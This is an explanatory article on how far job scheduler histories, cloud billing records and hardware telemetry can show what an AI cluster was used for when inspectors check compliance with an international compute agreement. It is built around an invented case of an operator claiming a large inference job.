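# Scheduler Logs, Cloud Bills and Telemetry as Evidence of What an AI Cluster Was Used For

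## What is being asked of a cluster's records?

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips, wired together in one or more data centers, on which companies build and run AI models. Software logs which jobs ran on which machines, a billing system charges customers for the time, sensors measure power use, and storage holds saved copies of models. Engineers and accountants use these operational records, which were designed without input from inspectors. But researchers have spent several years working out how states could check an agreement that limits what clusters may do. Under such an agreement, a company under suspicion would probably turn to these records first.

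In an invented case, two states have agreed to tell each other about any training run that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company in one of them has declared that a cluster of 10,000 AI chips is serving users, meaning that it answers questions people type into a chatbot. The other state monitors the site's power supply and heat from outside for three months and estimates that the chips ran close to full load day and night. Chatbot traffic normally falls when users sleep, while a large training run has no such daily rhythm, so the other state asks what the cluster was doing. The company replies that demand for the chatbot had fallen and that it reassigned the whole cluster to a customer, a publisher that used an existing model to translate a huge archive of documents. It offers its records as proof.

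The outside estimate is the most plausible part of the story. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of monitoring methods, lists energy monitoring and infrared imaging among the ways to find large clusters from a distance, and says analysts can roughly estimate the amount of computing from energy consumption.

In this field's terms, the company is the *operator* because it controls the cluster's hardware and system software. The publisher is a *tenant*, which runs work on the cluster without that control. The *inspector* ("verifier" in many papers) checks the operator's *declaration*, its formal statement of what the cluster is and does. Often there is no tenant, because large AI companies train their own models on their own machines, and the operator then produces every record.

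Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the model without changing its weights. Every chatbot reply is inference, and so is the translation job in the operator's story. Training and inference are similar on the chip because both are mostly multiplication and addition. Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers.

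Ordinary records seldom contain a FLOP count, though. What they contain is time, in chip-hours: one chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it did anything. The invented cluster ran up 10,000 × 24 × 90, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Getting from there to FLOP takes two more numbers, the chip's peak speed and its utilization, which is the useful work done as a share of what the chip could do at peak:

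total FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Suppose each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization the three months come to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold for reporting. At 10% they come to about 7.8 × 10²⁴, which is under it. The chip-hours are identical in both cases. (Monitoring software often displays a figure labelled "GPU utilization", which is something else: it shows only that the chip was busy, and a busy chip can still be doing a small fraction of what it could.)

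Whether an inspector needs a history of a cluster's use depends on how the agreement defines its threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, notes that a threshold can limit either total FLOP or FLOP per second. An inspector can check a limit on FLOP per second by counting the chips in the building, but a limit on total FLOP also covers past months, and a chip count today reveals very little about those.

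### Five claims in one explanation

The operator's one-sentence defence contains five separate claims, each harder to support than the last: a job occupied the chips; the chips did a certain amount of computing; that computing was inference; the inference used only the translation model; and the publisher wanted it done for the sake of the translations.

Occupancy is easy to establish. The scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns machines to them, has to track which chips are taken, so an entry for each allocation exists almost automatically. But occupancy proves very little here, because nobody doubts that the chips were busy, which is what raised the suspicion in the first place.

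The amount of computing depends on utilization as well as chip-hours, and in the example above the same chip-hours could reflect utilization rates that differ by a factor of four. An inspector therefore needs measurements from the machines, or at least a good estimate of how efficiently this kind of job usually runs.

Another question is whether the computing was training or inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, lists both the amount of computing and its split between training and inference among the things that parties could verify today or in the near future. That looks optimistic for the split. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that it would be difficult to distinguish types of work using measurements such as power draw when a well-resourced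 state is trying to hide something. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate disguise. That gap has begun to close. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cites two studies from the same year that did test disguises and adds a third, with encouraging results, but did not test an operator who tunes the disguise to the detector. The categories also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model generates a great many answers before the program adjusts its weights, so much of the computing in such a run is inference by any physical measure.

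It is harder still to show *which* model or project the work served. Two models of the same size and design can put nearly the same load on a chip. A job's name is not proof, because a user typed it. To tie computing to a particular model, an inspector needs something from the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, therefore proposes that declarations include model weights, training data, usage data and training code, all examined by technology that keeps them confidential. This is far more than a job log or an invoice contains.

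Purpose is different because no instrument measures it. A power meter measures current, a network counter counts bytes, and a scheduler records requests for machines. All of them would give the same readings whether the publisher planned to sell its translations or use them to train a new model. Purpose depends on what the people who ordered the work intended, so an inspector has to infer it from when the chips were occupied, how much they computed, what type of computing it was, which model ran, and whatever else the inspector knows about the customer. Sometimes the inference is strong. If the publisher's archive holds only a few thousand pages, translating it could not plausibly have taken 21.6 million chip-hours. But if the archive is huge, the records fit equally well with translating it for sale and translating it to produce training text.

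In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare checks that the United States could apply to AI chips sold abroad, and sort them by whether they establish where the chips are, who has them or what they do. They rate three of the location checks, including site visits, "high" for effectiveness. Of the two checks on use, they rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business "low", and auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider has given each customer "medium". These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but they are what one would expect if location can be observed and use has to be inferred.

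One way to avoid having to establish purpose is to write rules that don't depend on it. Baker and colleagues consider only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. They would replace a ban on frontier models for military purposes with something like a limit on training with weapons data. They concede that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military applications, so the rule does not cover everything it was meant to prevent. The approach works better in the invented case, where the agreement only obliges each state to report training runs above a certain size. The inspector needs to establish only whether an unreported run of that size took place, not what the publisher intended.

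### Who writes the records, and why

Four kinds of record bear on these claims. The scheduler keeps a *job history*, a list of the machines each job held and when, which it uses to share out the cluster and which managers use to see which team used what. The operator's billing system produces the *bill*, which charges a tenant or an internal department for what it reserved or consumed. Sensors and monitoring software on the machines produce *telemetry*, time-stamped readings of measures such as power, memory use and network traffic, so that engineers can spot faults before they spread. The training program saves *checkpoints*, copies of the model's weights, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of training, and the storage system lists them with their sizes and dates.

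The records correspond only loosely to the claims. A job history is mostly evidence that machines were occupied, and a bill adds who was supposed to pay for them. Telemetry gives evidence of the amount and type of computing. Checkpoints are the most closely tied of the four to a particular model, but their absence is hard to interpret because an operator can delete files. Using these records as evidence takes little extra work because they already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud providers keep data of this sort for billing, service optimisation and fraud detection. However, software under the operator's control writes nearly all of these records, which leaves room for forgery.

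### Declared uses and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues give the clearest account of where such evidence fits. They adapted to computing a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The framework begins with declarations, in which whoever owns or uses a large cluster reports what they own and what they did. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips, and the relevant uses are those that would occupy that many chips for several months.

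The inspector then has four things to check:

- that the operator really did the work it declared (their Subgoal 1.A);
- that this work complies with the rules (1.B);
- that the declared clusters did no large-scale work beyond what the operator declared (2.A);
- that no large undeclared clusters exist (2.B).

If all four hold, then nobody used large-scale computing against the rules. The scheme is only about as strong as the weakest of the four, because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected.

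Operational records belong to 1.A and 2.A. They don't show whether a model passes its safety tests, and one cluster's logs contain nothing about another cluster hidden elsewhere. Nuclear inspection rules also distinguish between declared and undeclared sites. The Straits Times' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* describes terms that allow snap inspections in Saudi Arabia only at declared sites. To inspect undeclared sites, the IAEA would need a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has not signed.

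The operator's records in the invented case may well prove that a translation job ran, which answers 1.A, but for 2.A the inspector also has to know that nothing else ran. The two questions are easy to confuse, and the operator has good reason to confuse them. In one arrangement in Kimpson's experiments, training ran as a second process on the same chip as the declared inference, using the capacity that the inference left spare. In a cluster set up that way, every record of the inference could be genuine and the declaration would still be false because it left out the training. To answer 2.A, the inspector therefore needs records that cover all the chips and all the hours, not just the records that an operator picks to support its story. Scher and Thiergart write that an operator would eventually have to argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation, and they warn that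 most methods of classifying work do not make that argument easy.

Baker and colleagues also list six kinds of mechanism that could each, if fully built, verify compliance: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An operator's own logs and invoices are not among them, and in this scheme would be part of the declaration that needs checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the same subgoals but a different method. The inspector captures and time-stamps all traffic in and out of the data center, and the operator must later show that its declared work matches. The paper stresses that this record is only raw evidence, and that somebody still has to judge whether the declaration is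 correct and whether the work complied. A scheduler log is also raw evidence, and is weaker because the party under suspicion made it.

### No agreement to inspect under

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement gives inspectors access to clusters or their records. The closest that rival states have come is the new dialogue between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes it as an exchange of practices for testing models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes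 this commitment.

There is more talk of auditing inside the United States, but it concerns the safety of models. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report of a White House statement, says that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has gone further and asked for a federal law with mandatory audits and independent assessors working inside the companies. His proposal also concerns companies' safety practices, not a cluster's past use.

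Researchers give fairly similar estimates of how far off real inspections are. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of development. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years with a serious effort that included building and installing new verification hardware.

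For now, the evidence on what operational records can prove has to come from experiments on chips, the ordinary practice of people who run and bill for clusters, and inspection regimes in other fields. The first real test may come from export controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Rented computing leaves no shipment to trace, so anyone enforcing such a rule will have to ask the data center who its tenants were and how much they used.

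## What does a job scheduler's history show?

Suppose the operator in the invented case hands over its job history first, and one entry, for a job named "translate-archive", covers 4,096 of the 10,000 chips for 21 days. The scheduler measured some parts of that entry and a person typed the others, so an inspector has to separate the measured parts from the typed ones before relying on it.

### From submission to record

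The scheduler in most published studies of AI clusters is Slurm, open-source software that Meta, Harvard and many others run on their machines. To use such a cluster, an engineer writes a job script, a short text file that usually requests machines at the top and then lists the commands to run. She submits it with a name, a time limit and an account, which is the project or customer that the usage counts against. Slurm gives the job a number, records her login name and the submission time, and puts the job in a queue.

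A large training job needs all its machines at once, so it waits until enough are available. Slurm then assigns the machines, records which ones and when, and starts the script. If the site has set this up, Slurm also tracks how much processor time and memory the job uses, but it does not examine what the program is computing. When the script finishes, someone stops it, or a machine breaks, Slurm records the time and an exit state such as COMPLETED, FAILED or CANCELLED, and the finished record goes to a database.

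*Accounting and Resource Limits*, a manual page from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, lists what a basic record contains: job name, user name, allocated machines, start time, completion time and exit status. A site can keep more information, such as the full text of the job script. Slurm stores no accounting records until an administrator configures it to, and a setting called "nojobs" lets a site enforce usage limits without storing any job information.

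| Field | Where it comes from | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | Slurm, from the login | Several people can share a login |
| Account | The user chooses; the site can restrict the choice | Identifies who answers for the usage, not what the work was |
| Job name, workload label | The user types them | Can be any text at all |
| Time limit | The user requests it | Often a bad guess |
| Machines allocated | Slurm assigns them | Includes machines that sat idle |
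| Start and end times | Slurm observes them | A repair can replace a missing end time |
| Exit state | Slurm, partly from a code that the program returns | A program can report success after doing nothing |
| Job script (optional) | The user writes it; Slurm keeps a copy | Names the programs it starts but does not contain them |

Some weaknesses in scheduler records are large. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) studied 7,399 jobs that 150 people ran over ten days on a university cluster with 319 chips. Only about a fifth of the time limits were within a factor of two of the job's actual run time. They also found 1,043 jobs that lasted under a minute and never used their assigned chips, 1,041 of which completed successfully.

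A job's recorded end time can be wrong even when nobody meant to deceive anyone. Slurm's records sometimes list a job as running when the scheduler is no longer tracking it. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for Slurm's account-management tool, describes a repair command that sets the end of such a job to the latest of its submission, eligibility and start times. For a job that had begun, that is normally the start time, so a job that held thousands of chips for days can appear in the history with a run time of zero.

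Many companies now run AI jobs on Kubernetes, which Google designed to keep online services running. Its basic unit is the pod, a small group of packaged programs that run together on one machine, so a job on hundreds of machines appears as hundreds of pods. A pod's description includes the name of the software package and often the command that starts it, which is more than Slurm's basic record contains. But Kubernetes has no built-in accounting database, so when someone deletes a finished pod, its entry disappears unless the operator has copied it elsewhere.

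Operators can fill that gap. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran one cluster, Seren, on Slurm and another, Kalos, on Kubernetes. For *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the lab's researchers collected much the same fields from both: submission, start and end times, final status, requested resources and the directory the job worked in. So an inspector of a Kubernetes cluster has to ask what the operator added to it.

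### The most a job can have computed

The machine list and the two times are enough to calculate chip-hours. For the translation job, that is 4,096 × 24 × 21, or 2,064,384. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, for years the standard format for training. If every chip had run at that speed for the whole 21 days, the total would be:

2,064,384 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second ≈ 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

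At a more realistic 40% utilization, it would be about 2.9 × 10²⁴. Both figures are below the invented agreement's threshold of 10²⁵. If the job used 16-bit numbers and the times and machine list are right, it could not have been a reportable training run on its own. A false job name would not change this, because the user typed none of the inputs to the calculation.

However, the upper bound depends on the number format, which Slurm does not record. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, and the job's upper bound rises to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The job could realistically have used 8-bit numbers. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s and uses 1,979 trillion as the peak when reporting training benchmarks. The chips in that cluster sustained between 711 and 815 trillion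 FLOP per second, or 36% to 41% of that peak. The translation job would have needed about 68% to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a violation still looks unlikely, but the log no longer rules one out.

An inspector should therefore calculate the bound from the fastest format the chip supports. For H100s and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, any piece of work below about 1.4 million chip-hours is too small to have reached the threshold. The bound cannot rule out the invented cluster as a whole, because the 21.6 million chip-hours it used in three months allow for about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP even with 16-bit numbers, more than seven times the threshold. But an inspector can use the bound to separate the many entries in a long history that are too small to matter from the few that need explaining.

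Idle chips make the bound looser but not wrong. Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer, has four AI chips in each machine, and Slurm assigns all four even to a user who asks for one (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*). On the university cluster, Sheinberg and colleagues found that jobs that left their chips completely idle took up 2.8% of all reserved chip time. Missing time is a more serious problem because it makes the bound too low. One cause is the repair that leaves a job with no run time. Another is a long database outage, because Slurm queues new records until the database returns and starts dropping messages if the queue fills up, according to SchedMD.

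Even a perfect log would not show what type of computing was done. The 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have gone into translating documents or training a model, and no standard field separates the two. Balamurugan and Bush (2026), in *OmniPilot*, faced this limit with no adversary involved. They wanted to use records of 500,000 Slurm jobs from the Kempner Institute's cluster at Harvard to predict how fast a language model would run on different chips. They concluded that the records could not support such predictions across the cluster, because these covered how a chip was used but "not what workload ran on it". Their main results come from 460 of their own benchmark runs, where they knew the workload. They could use the cluster's history only to estimate job failure rates and demand.

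### Do training runs stand out?

If no field records the type of work, the shape of a job might still suggest it. The usual picture of a large training run is thousands of chips held together for weeks, with restarts whenever something breaks. Published histories from AI clusters support the part about size:

| Cluster | Chips | Jobs counted | Share of jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
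| Kalos, Shanghai, 2023 | 2,416 | Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Seren, Shanghai, 2023 | 2,288 | Pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Meta RSC-1 | about 16,000 | 256 chips or more | under 10% | over 66% |
| Meta RSC-2 | about 8,000 | 256 chips or more | under 10% | over 52% |
| SAKURAONE, 2024–25 | 800 | 17 machines (136 chips) or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training a language model. The Shanghai figures cover about 684,000 jobs over six months, excluding jobs that used no AI chips. The Meta figures come from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours over eleven months. A handful of large jobs accounts for most of the computing on all five clusters, so an inspector looking for one big training run can ignore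 nearly all the entries.

These studies don't establish that a large job is a training job. Only the Shanghai rows count jobs by type, and the researchers assigned types from the division that ran the job and from details such as its name. The Shanghai clusters had no serving jobs because the laboratory answered users from a separate cluster. SAKURAONE spent the period on a single project, which adapted existing language models to medical work. On clusters like these, a large job is nearly always training because hardly anyone had a reason to run anything else at that size. The invented cluster was built to serve users, and its operator claims to have run a huge inference job. These studies provide little evidence about such jobs, though there is one hint that they exist. When Konishi and colleagues worked out how much storage SAKURAONE needed, they allowed for "data generation" on up to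 100 machines, which is the whole cluster. If that means having a model write text for later training, as it often does, an inference job would have been as large as any training job there.

Job duration is a less reliable guide to a cluster's use than it may seem, because it depends heavily on the site's rules. Meta's clusters stop every job after seven days, so a 21-day run there would appear as at least three jobs. Under Perlmutter's 48-hour limit, it would appear as at least eleven. On both Shanghai clusters, fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day, although pretraining took most of the chip time; *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* attributes this to frequent failures. SAKURAONE allowed longer jobs, and 13.6% of its jobs on 17 to 32 machines ran for over a week.

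An inspector has to join the pieces of a run before applying any threshold. This is easy when a failed health check stops a job on Meta's clusters, because Slurm puts the job back in the queue under the same number. A job that a person resubmits by hand gets a new number, and only circumstantial evidence links it to the earlier one: the same user, the same directory, the same number of machines, and a start soon after the last piece ended. To reconstruct two of their own training runs, the Shanghai researchers used logs written by the training programs. Those logs included the step at which each attempt started and stopped, which Slurm's basic record does not. An attempt that resumes near the point where the last one stopped is almost certainly part of the same run.

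Job statistics depend on what counts as one job. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) discusses an older Microsoft dataset that records a job and all its retries as one entry. Counting each attempt separately lowers the average duration to 17,398 seconds, a little under five hours.

Restarts are more interesting, because hardware causes many of them and hardware fails at a roughly predictable rate. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per thousand machine-days on Meta's larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller one. The translation job would have used 512 machines of eight chips each for 21 days, which is 10,752 machine-days. At Meta's rates, that means somewhere between 25 and 70 failures. SAKURAONE's record gives a similar answer: 21 faults on 100 machines in three months, or about 2.3 per thousand machine-days. So an honest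 history of such a job ought to be messy, and one unbroken 21-day entry would need an explanation. (There is an innocent one. Some software can replace a broken machine and carry on inside the same allocation, and Slurm would then have no restart to record.)

But inference jobs fail too, although fewer chips have to stop when they do. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so one failure can stop thousands of them. An archive can be translated in independent batches, so the easy way to run the work is as hundreds of small jobs, each of which fails and restarts alone. If the history shows all 4,096 chips stopping and starting together dozens of times, the inspector should ask why a translation job ran that way. The operator could plausibly reply that a single large job was simpler to submit, although running it that way would be wasteful.

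A job's exit state is another clue. On SAKURAONE, 73.5% of chip time went to jobs that ended as CANCELLED. Konishi and colleagues explain that engineers tend to deliberately set a training run's maximum length too high, watch its progress, and stop it when it no longer improves. In Shanghai, completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of the chip time. A translation job ends when it reaches the last document, so it would probably finish as COMPLETED. The exit state is weak evidence on its own, because a few extra lines in a script can make a training program exit cleanly whenever its owner wants.

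### Working out what jobs were for

Researchers who study clusters often need to know what jobs were for, but the scheduler has no field for this. They have found several ways to infer it, most commonly from the jobs' labels. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses keywords in the job metadata to sort jobs on an academic cluster into serving, batch inference, training and "others". The Shanghai researchers did something similar and still had a category of unclassified jobs. Many job names are uninformative because Slurm uses the script's file name when the user doesn't supply one, and many scripts have names like "run.sh".

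These methods work well enough when users have no reason to mislead anyone. But a keyword search would classify "translate-archive" as batch inference, which is what a dishonest operator would want. Labels are stronger evidence when they count against the party that supplies them. If the same history contains a job called "pretrain-v3" from a month in which the operator declared only inference, the name is close to an admission. An ordinary label that a customer used consistently for a year before anyone raised a question is also stronger evidence than one that first appears in the disputed weeks, provided nobody has edited the record since.

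Another approach is to identify the user. Sheinberg and colleagues used group memberships to infer which departments used the university's chips. Chemistry had the largest share, with 38.2% of reserved chip time. A group list kept for other reasons is harder to falsify than a job name, but it doesn't show what the user ran. A chemist's job can be a simulation or a language model. In the invented case, the same method would at best show that the publisher was the customer.

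Cankur and colleagues studied how 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in March 2025 used their chips. Slurm's records included times and machines but no hardware measurements, while the monitoring system had readings from every chip at ten-second intervals but no job numbers. They matched each reading to the job that Slurm had assigned to that machine at that time. This is fairly safe when jobs are allocated whole machines, because each reading then normally belongs to only one job. Where jobs share a machine, the match would also need a record of which chips each job held. One can then try to classify the jobs from their matched measurements.

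System messages, the short notices that computers constantly write about their own operation, are a newer possible source of evidence. *A Scalable Pattern Mining Workflow for Interpretable Machine Log Analysis* (Shilpika, Lusch and colleagues, 2026) describes stripping the variable parts out of such messages on a very large supercomputer and counting the patterns that remained. On one day in February 2026, some groups of projects produced similar mixtures of messages, while certain patterns appeared in only one project. Users don't type most of these messages, so an inspector could compare the disputed job's mixture with those of a known training run and a known inference run on the same machines. However, similar messages mainly indicate similar software, and a translation job may use much of the same software as a training job.

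### Work inside and outside the entries

All of this assumes that one entry corresponds to one piece of work, but an entry can cover several. A user can reserve 4,096 chips for three weeks and run a different program on them every day, and the history will contain one job with one name. Slurm can log *steps*, parts of a job that the user launches separately, but a single step can start any number of programs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* recommends packing several model tests into one job to save the time spent reloading the model for each test. The arrangement in Kimpson's experiments, where a training process ran on the same chips as the declared inference, would also fit inside a single entry. The chip-hour bound still holds in these cases because it covers everything that the assigned chips did, but the job's label can't be relied on to describe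 all of that work.

Work can also bypass the scheduler. An administrator can usually log in to a machine and start a program directly, or take a group of machines out of Slurm's control and manage them with something else. Slurm then records no job, so the upper bound leaves out those chip-hours too.

The monitoring data might still reveal such work, but researchers normally discard that part. Before their analysis, Cankur and colleagues deleted readings that matched no job in Slurm's records. They also dropped jobs from staff accounts because these were often maintenance or testing. Both steps are sensible for a study of ordinary users, but an inspector would want to keep the data they removed. A busy chip with no job assigned to it is a sign that the history is incomplete, and the operator's own staff are best placed to run work that the history leaves out.

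## What can cloud bills prove?

The operator's next piece of evidence is the bill it sent the publisher. The operator's software produced this record too, but a customer who owes money for two million chip-hours has a strong reason to check the number, whereas hardly anyone outside a company reads its job history.

The usage record behind an invoice can contain a separate line for every machine and every hour, so it helps an inspector far more than the invoice total does. Providers lay these records out differently, but FOCUS (2026), an open specification for billing data, offers a common set of fields. The FinOps Foundation, the industry group behind FOCUS, notes that a usage record shows what a customer used but not what ended up on its invoice, and that accounts staff can't always match the two. An inspector should ask for the usage record, the invoice and proof of payment, which shows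 that the customer accepted the charge.

### What a line contains

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), publishes a definition of every field in its usage records. If the invented operator used the format in AWS's *Line item details*, the lines for the translation job would contain roughly this:

| Field | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The publisher's account number | Who answers for the usage |
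| Product code | Amazon EC2 | That the customer rented machines, for any kind of work |
| Operation | RunInstances | That someone started a machine |
| Usage type | A code for region and machine model | Where the machine was and how many chips it had |
| Start, end and amount | One hour | Occupancy, and an upper bound on the computing |
| Resource ID (optional) | The ID of one machine | Which logs and sensor readings to compare |
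| Charge type | Usage, fee, credit or refund | Whether the line records use, a payment or a correction |
| Tags | "translate-archive" | What the customer chose to write |

The bill lists storage and data transfer separately from machine time. The job held 512 machines for 504 hours, so the bill should show 258,048 machine-hours. At eight chips per machine, that is 2,064,384 chip-hours, the same figure as in the job history. If the two records disagree, the operator needs to explain the difference.

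If they agree, the bill supports the claim that a job occupied the chips, and it sets the same upper bound on the amount of computing. It gives very little information about the type of job. EC2 is AWS's name for rented machines in general. When AWS (2023) launched Capacity Blocks, a way to reserve groups of H100 chips for up to 14 days, it advertised them for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), prototyping and surges in demand. Customers would see the same product code for any of these uses.

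The tags are no better as evidence than job names, because customers can choose them. AWS's *Resource tags details* gives "creator", "name" and "owner" as examples of customer-defined tags.

### Paying for chips without using them

A charge on a cloud bill does not prove that the customer used the chips. AI chips are scarce, so customers often reserve them in advance, and they pay for the reservation whether or not they use it. For example, AWS charges the full price of a Capacity Block when the customer books it, which can be up to eight weeks before the start date, and does not allow cancellations. A customer could book 512 chips for two weeks, never start a machine, and owe the same reservation fee as a customer who ran them continuously. The date of a charge can also mislead, because a payment in March may be for chips reserved for May.

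In the invented case, the bill and the bank transfer would both be genuine even if the publisher had reserved and paid for 4,096 chips without using them, and the operator had trained a model on them instead.

Some bills help show whether a customer used the machines it reserved. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists two charges, a reservation fee and an operating-system fee that applies only while machines are running. A reservation billed without an operating-system fee suggests that nobody switched the machines on, unless the customer chose a free operating system. Bills in the common format, FOCUS, give more direct evidence, because its *Capacity Reservation Status* rules require a provider that offers reservations to mark each usage charge for reserved capacity as "Used" or "Unused".

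Even "Used" means only that the customer took up the reserved capacity, and a running machine can have idle chips. The account that paid may also differ from the one that used the capacity, because AWS lets an organisation share a block among its teams. An inspector should also read the following months' records before concluding that the customer paid, since AWS sometimes revises a finished report after granting a credit or refund.

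A bill is still an upper bound on one customer's computing, since unused hours only make the bound looser. But bills cover only the time the operator sold, so they omit any chips it kept for itself.

### Tokens and terabytes

Some cloud services charge for the work instead of the machine. A customer can send text to a model that the provider runs and pay by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Or it can use a managed training service, where the provider sets up the machines and runs the training job. For these services, the product code does indicate the type of work, because the provider's own software did it. A charge for tokens is good evidence of inference and often identifies the model too. A charge for managed training is somewhat weaker evidence of training, because some of these services run any program the customer supplies.

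A token count also gives the amount of computing. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the standard estimate for training a language model, which is six operations per weight for each token. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) puts the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, at about twice the computing of the forward pass, which produces the output. Inference needs only the forward pass, so:

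inference FLOP ≈ 2 × weights × tokens

Suppose the translation model has 100 billion weights. At 40% utilization, the job used about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to process 14.5 trillion tokens. If the model reads 500 tokens and writes 500 for each page, that is 14.5 billion pages, or 48 million books of 300 pages. An archive that size would be remarkable for a publisher. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, and with a model ten times larger and 10% utilization, it falls to 1.2 million books. The inspector can still compare the estimate with the publisher's catalogue. If the publisher had paid by the token, the bill would show the number of tokens directly.

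When the customer rents machines instead, data transfer offers a cruder check. At about two kilobytes a page, 14.5 billion translated pages take up 29 terabytes, or perhaps a third of that after compression, and the publisher has to receive them somehow. A finished model with 100 billion weights takes up only about 0.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If the operator's records show that almost nothing left the cluster, the translation claim is doubtful, unless the publisher keeps its archive in the operator's storage. Heavy traffic is weaker evidence, because anyone can send meaningless data. AWS also leaves the resource ID blank for data transfers, so an inspector can tie the traffic to an account but not to a particular machine.

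SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) reports that companies are struggling to fit tokens into billing frameworks not designed for them. The FinOps Foundation plans to add token pricing in version 1.5 of its standard. For now, an inspector reading token bills has to work with each provider's own units and product names.

### How much do providers already know?

The idea of using this data for oversight owes a lot to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that companies renting out AI chips could help AI regulators as banks help fight money laundering, by keeping records, checking what customers tell them and, if necessary, cutting customers off. Its central technical claim is that providers can estimate the type and amount of a customer's computing without looking at the customer's code or data. It bases this on public documents, earlier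 research and interviews with six providers, who said they often already collected the relevant measurements to improve their services.

The claim about the amount of computing has held up well, at least on paper. Heim and colleagues start with a "theoretical" budget, calculated from chip-hours, peak speed and an assumed utilization. Readings from the hardware can then replace some of the assumptions. Avellar and Grunewald proposed an audit based on this method, in which cloud providers would report each customer's total FLOP twice a year and check the sum of the customer's jobs against the hours the customer paid for. A provider that can't measure utilization would use a default figure, which makes the result an estimate rather than an upper bound. With a default of 40%, a customer who achieved 60% would appear to have done a third less computing than it did. Avellar and Grunewald class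 the audit as novel, meaning that nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls.

Cloud bills give only a rough indication of the type of workload. The simplest method in Heim and colleagues is to look at what hardware the customer ordered. In 2024, an order for tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them was much more likely to be for large-scale training. This was a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is less useful when an operator admits to running a huge job and says it was inference. Balamurugan and Bush later met the same problem in the Harvard cluster's job records. Heim and colleagues knew that hardware orders were a coarse guide, so for more precise classification they turned to network traffic and chip activity, which are telemetry and don't normally appear on a bill.

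### Whose bill is it?

According to Heim and colleagues, customers would find it "highly difficult or impossible" to alter the billing data that providers hold. This strongly supports using bills as evidence when the suspect is a tenant. In the invented case, however, the suspect is the operator, whose own system produced the bill.

Financial auditors who want to know how much money a company has ask its bank to reply to them directly, because the company could have altered its own copy of the statement. An inspector who suspects a cloud customer should likewise get the usage record from the provider. An inspector who suspects the provider should get the customer's copy from the customer and the payment record from a bank.

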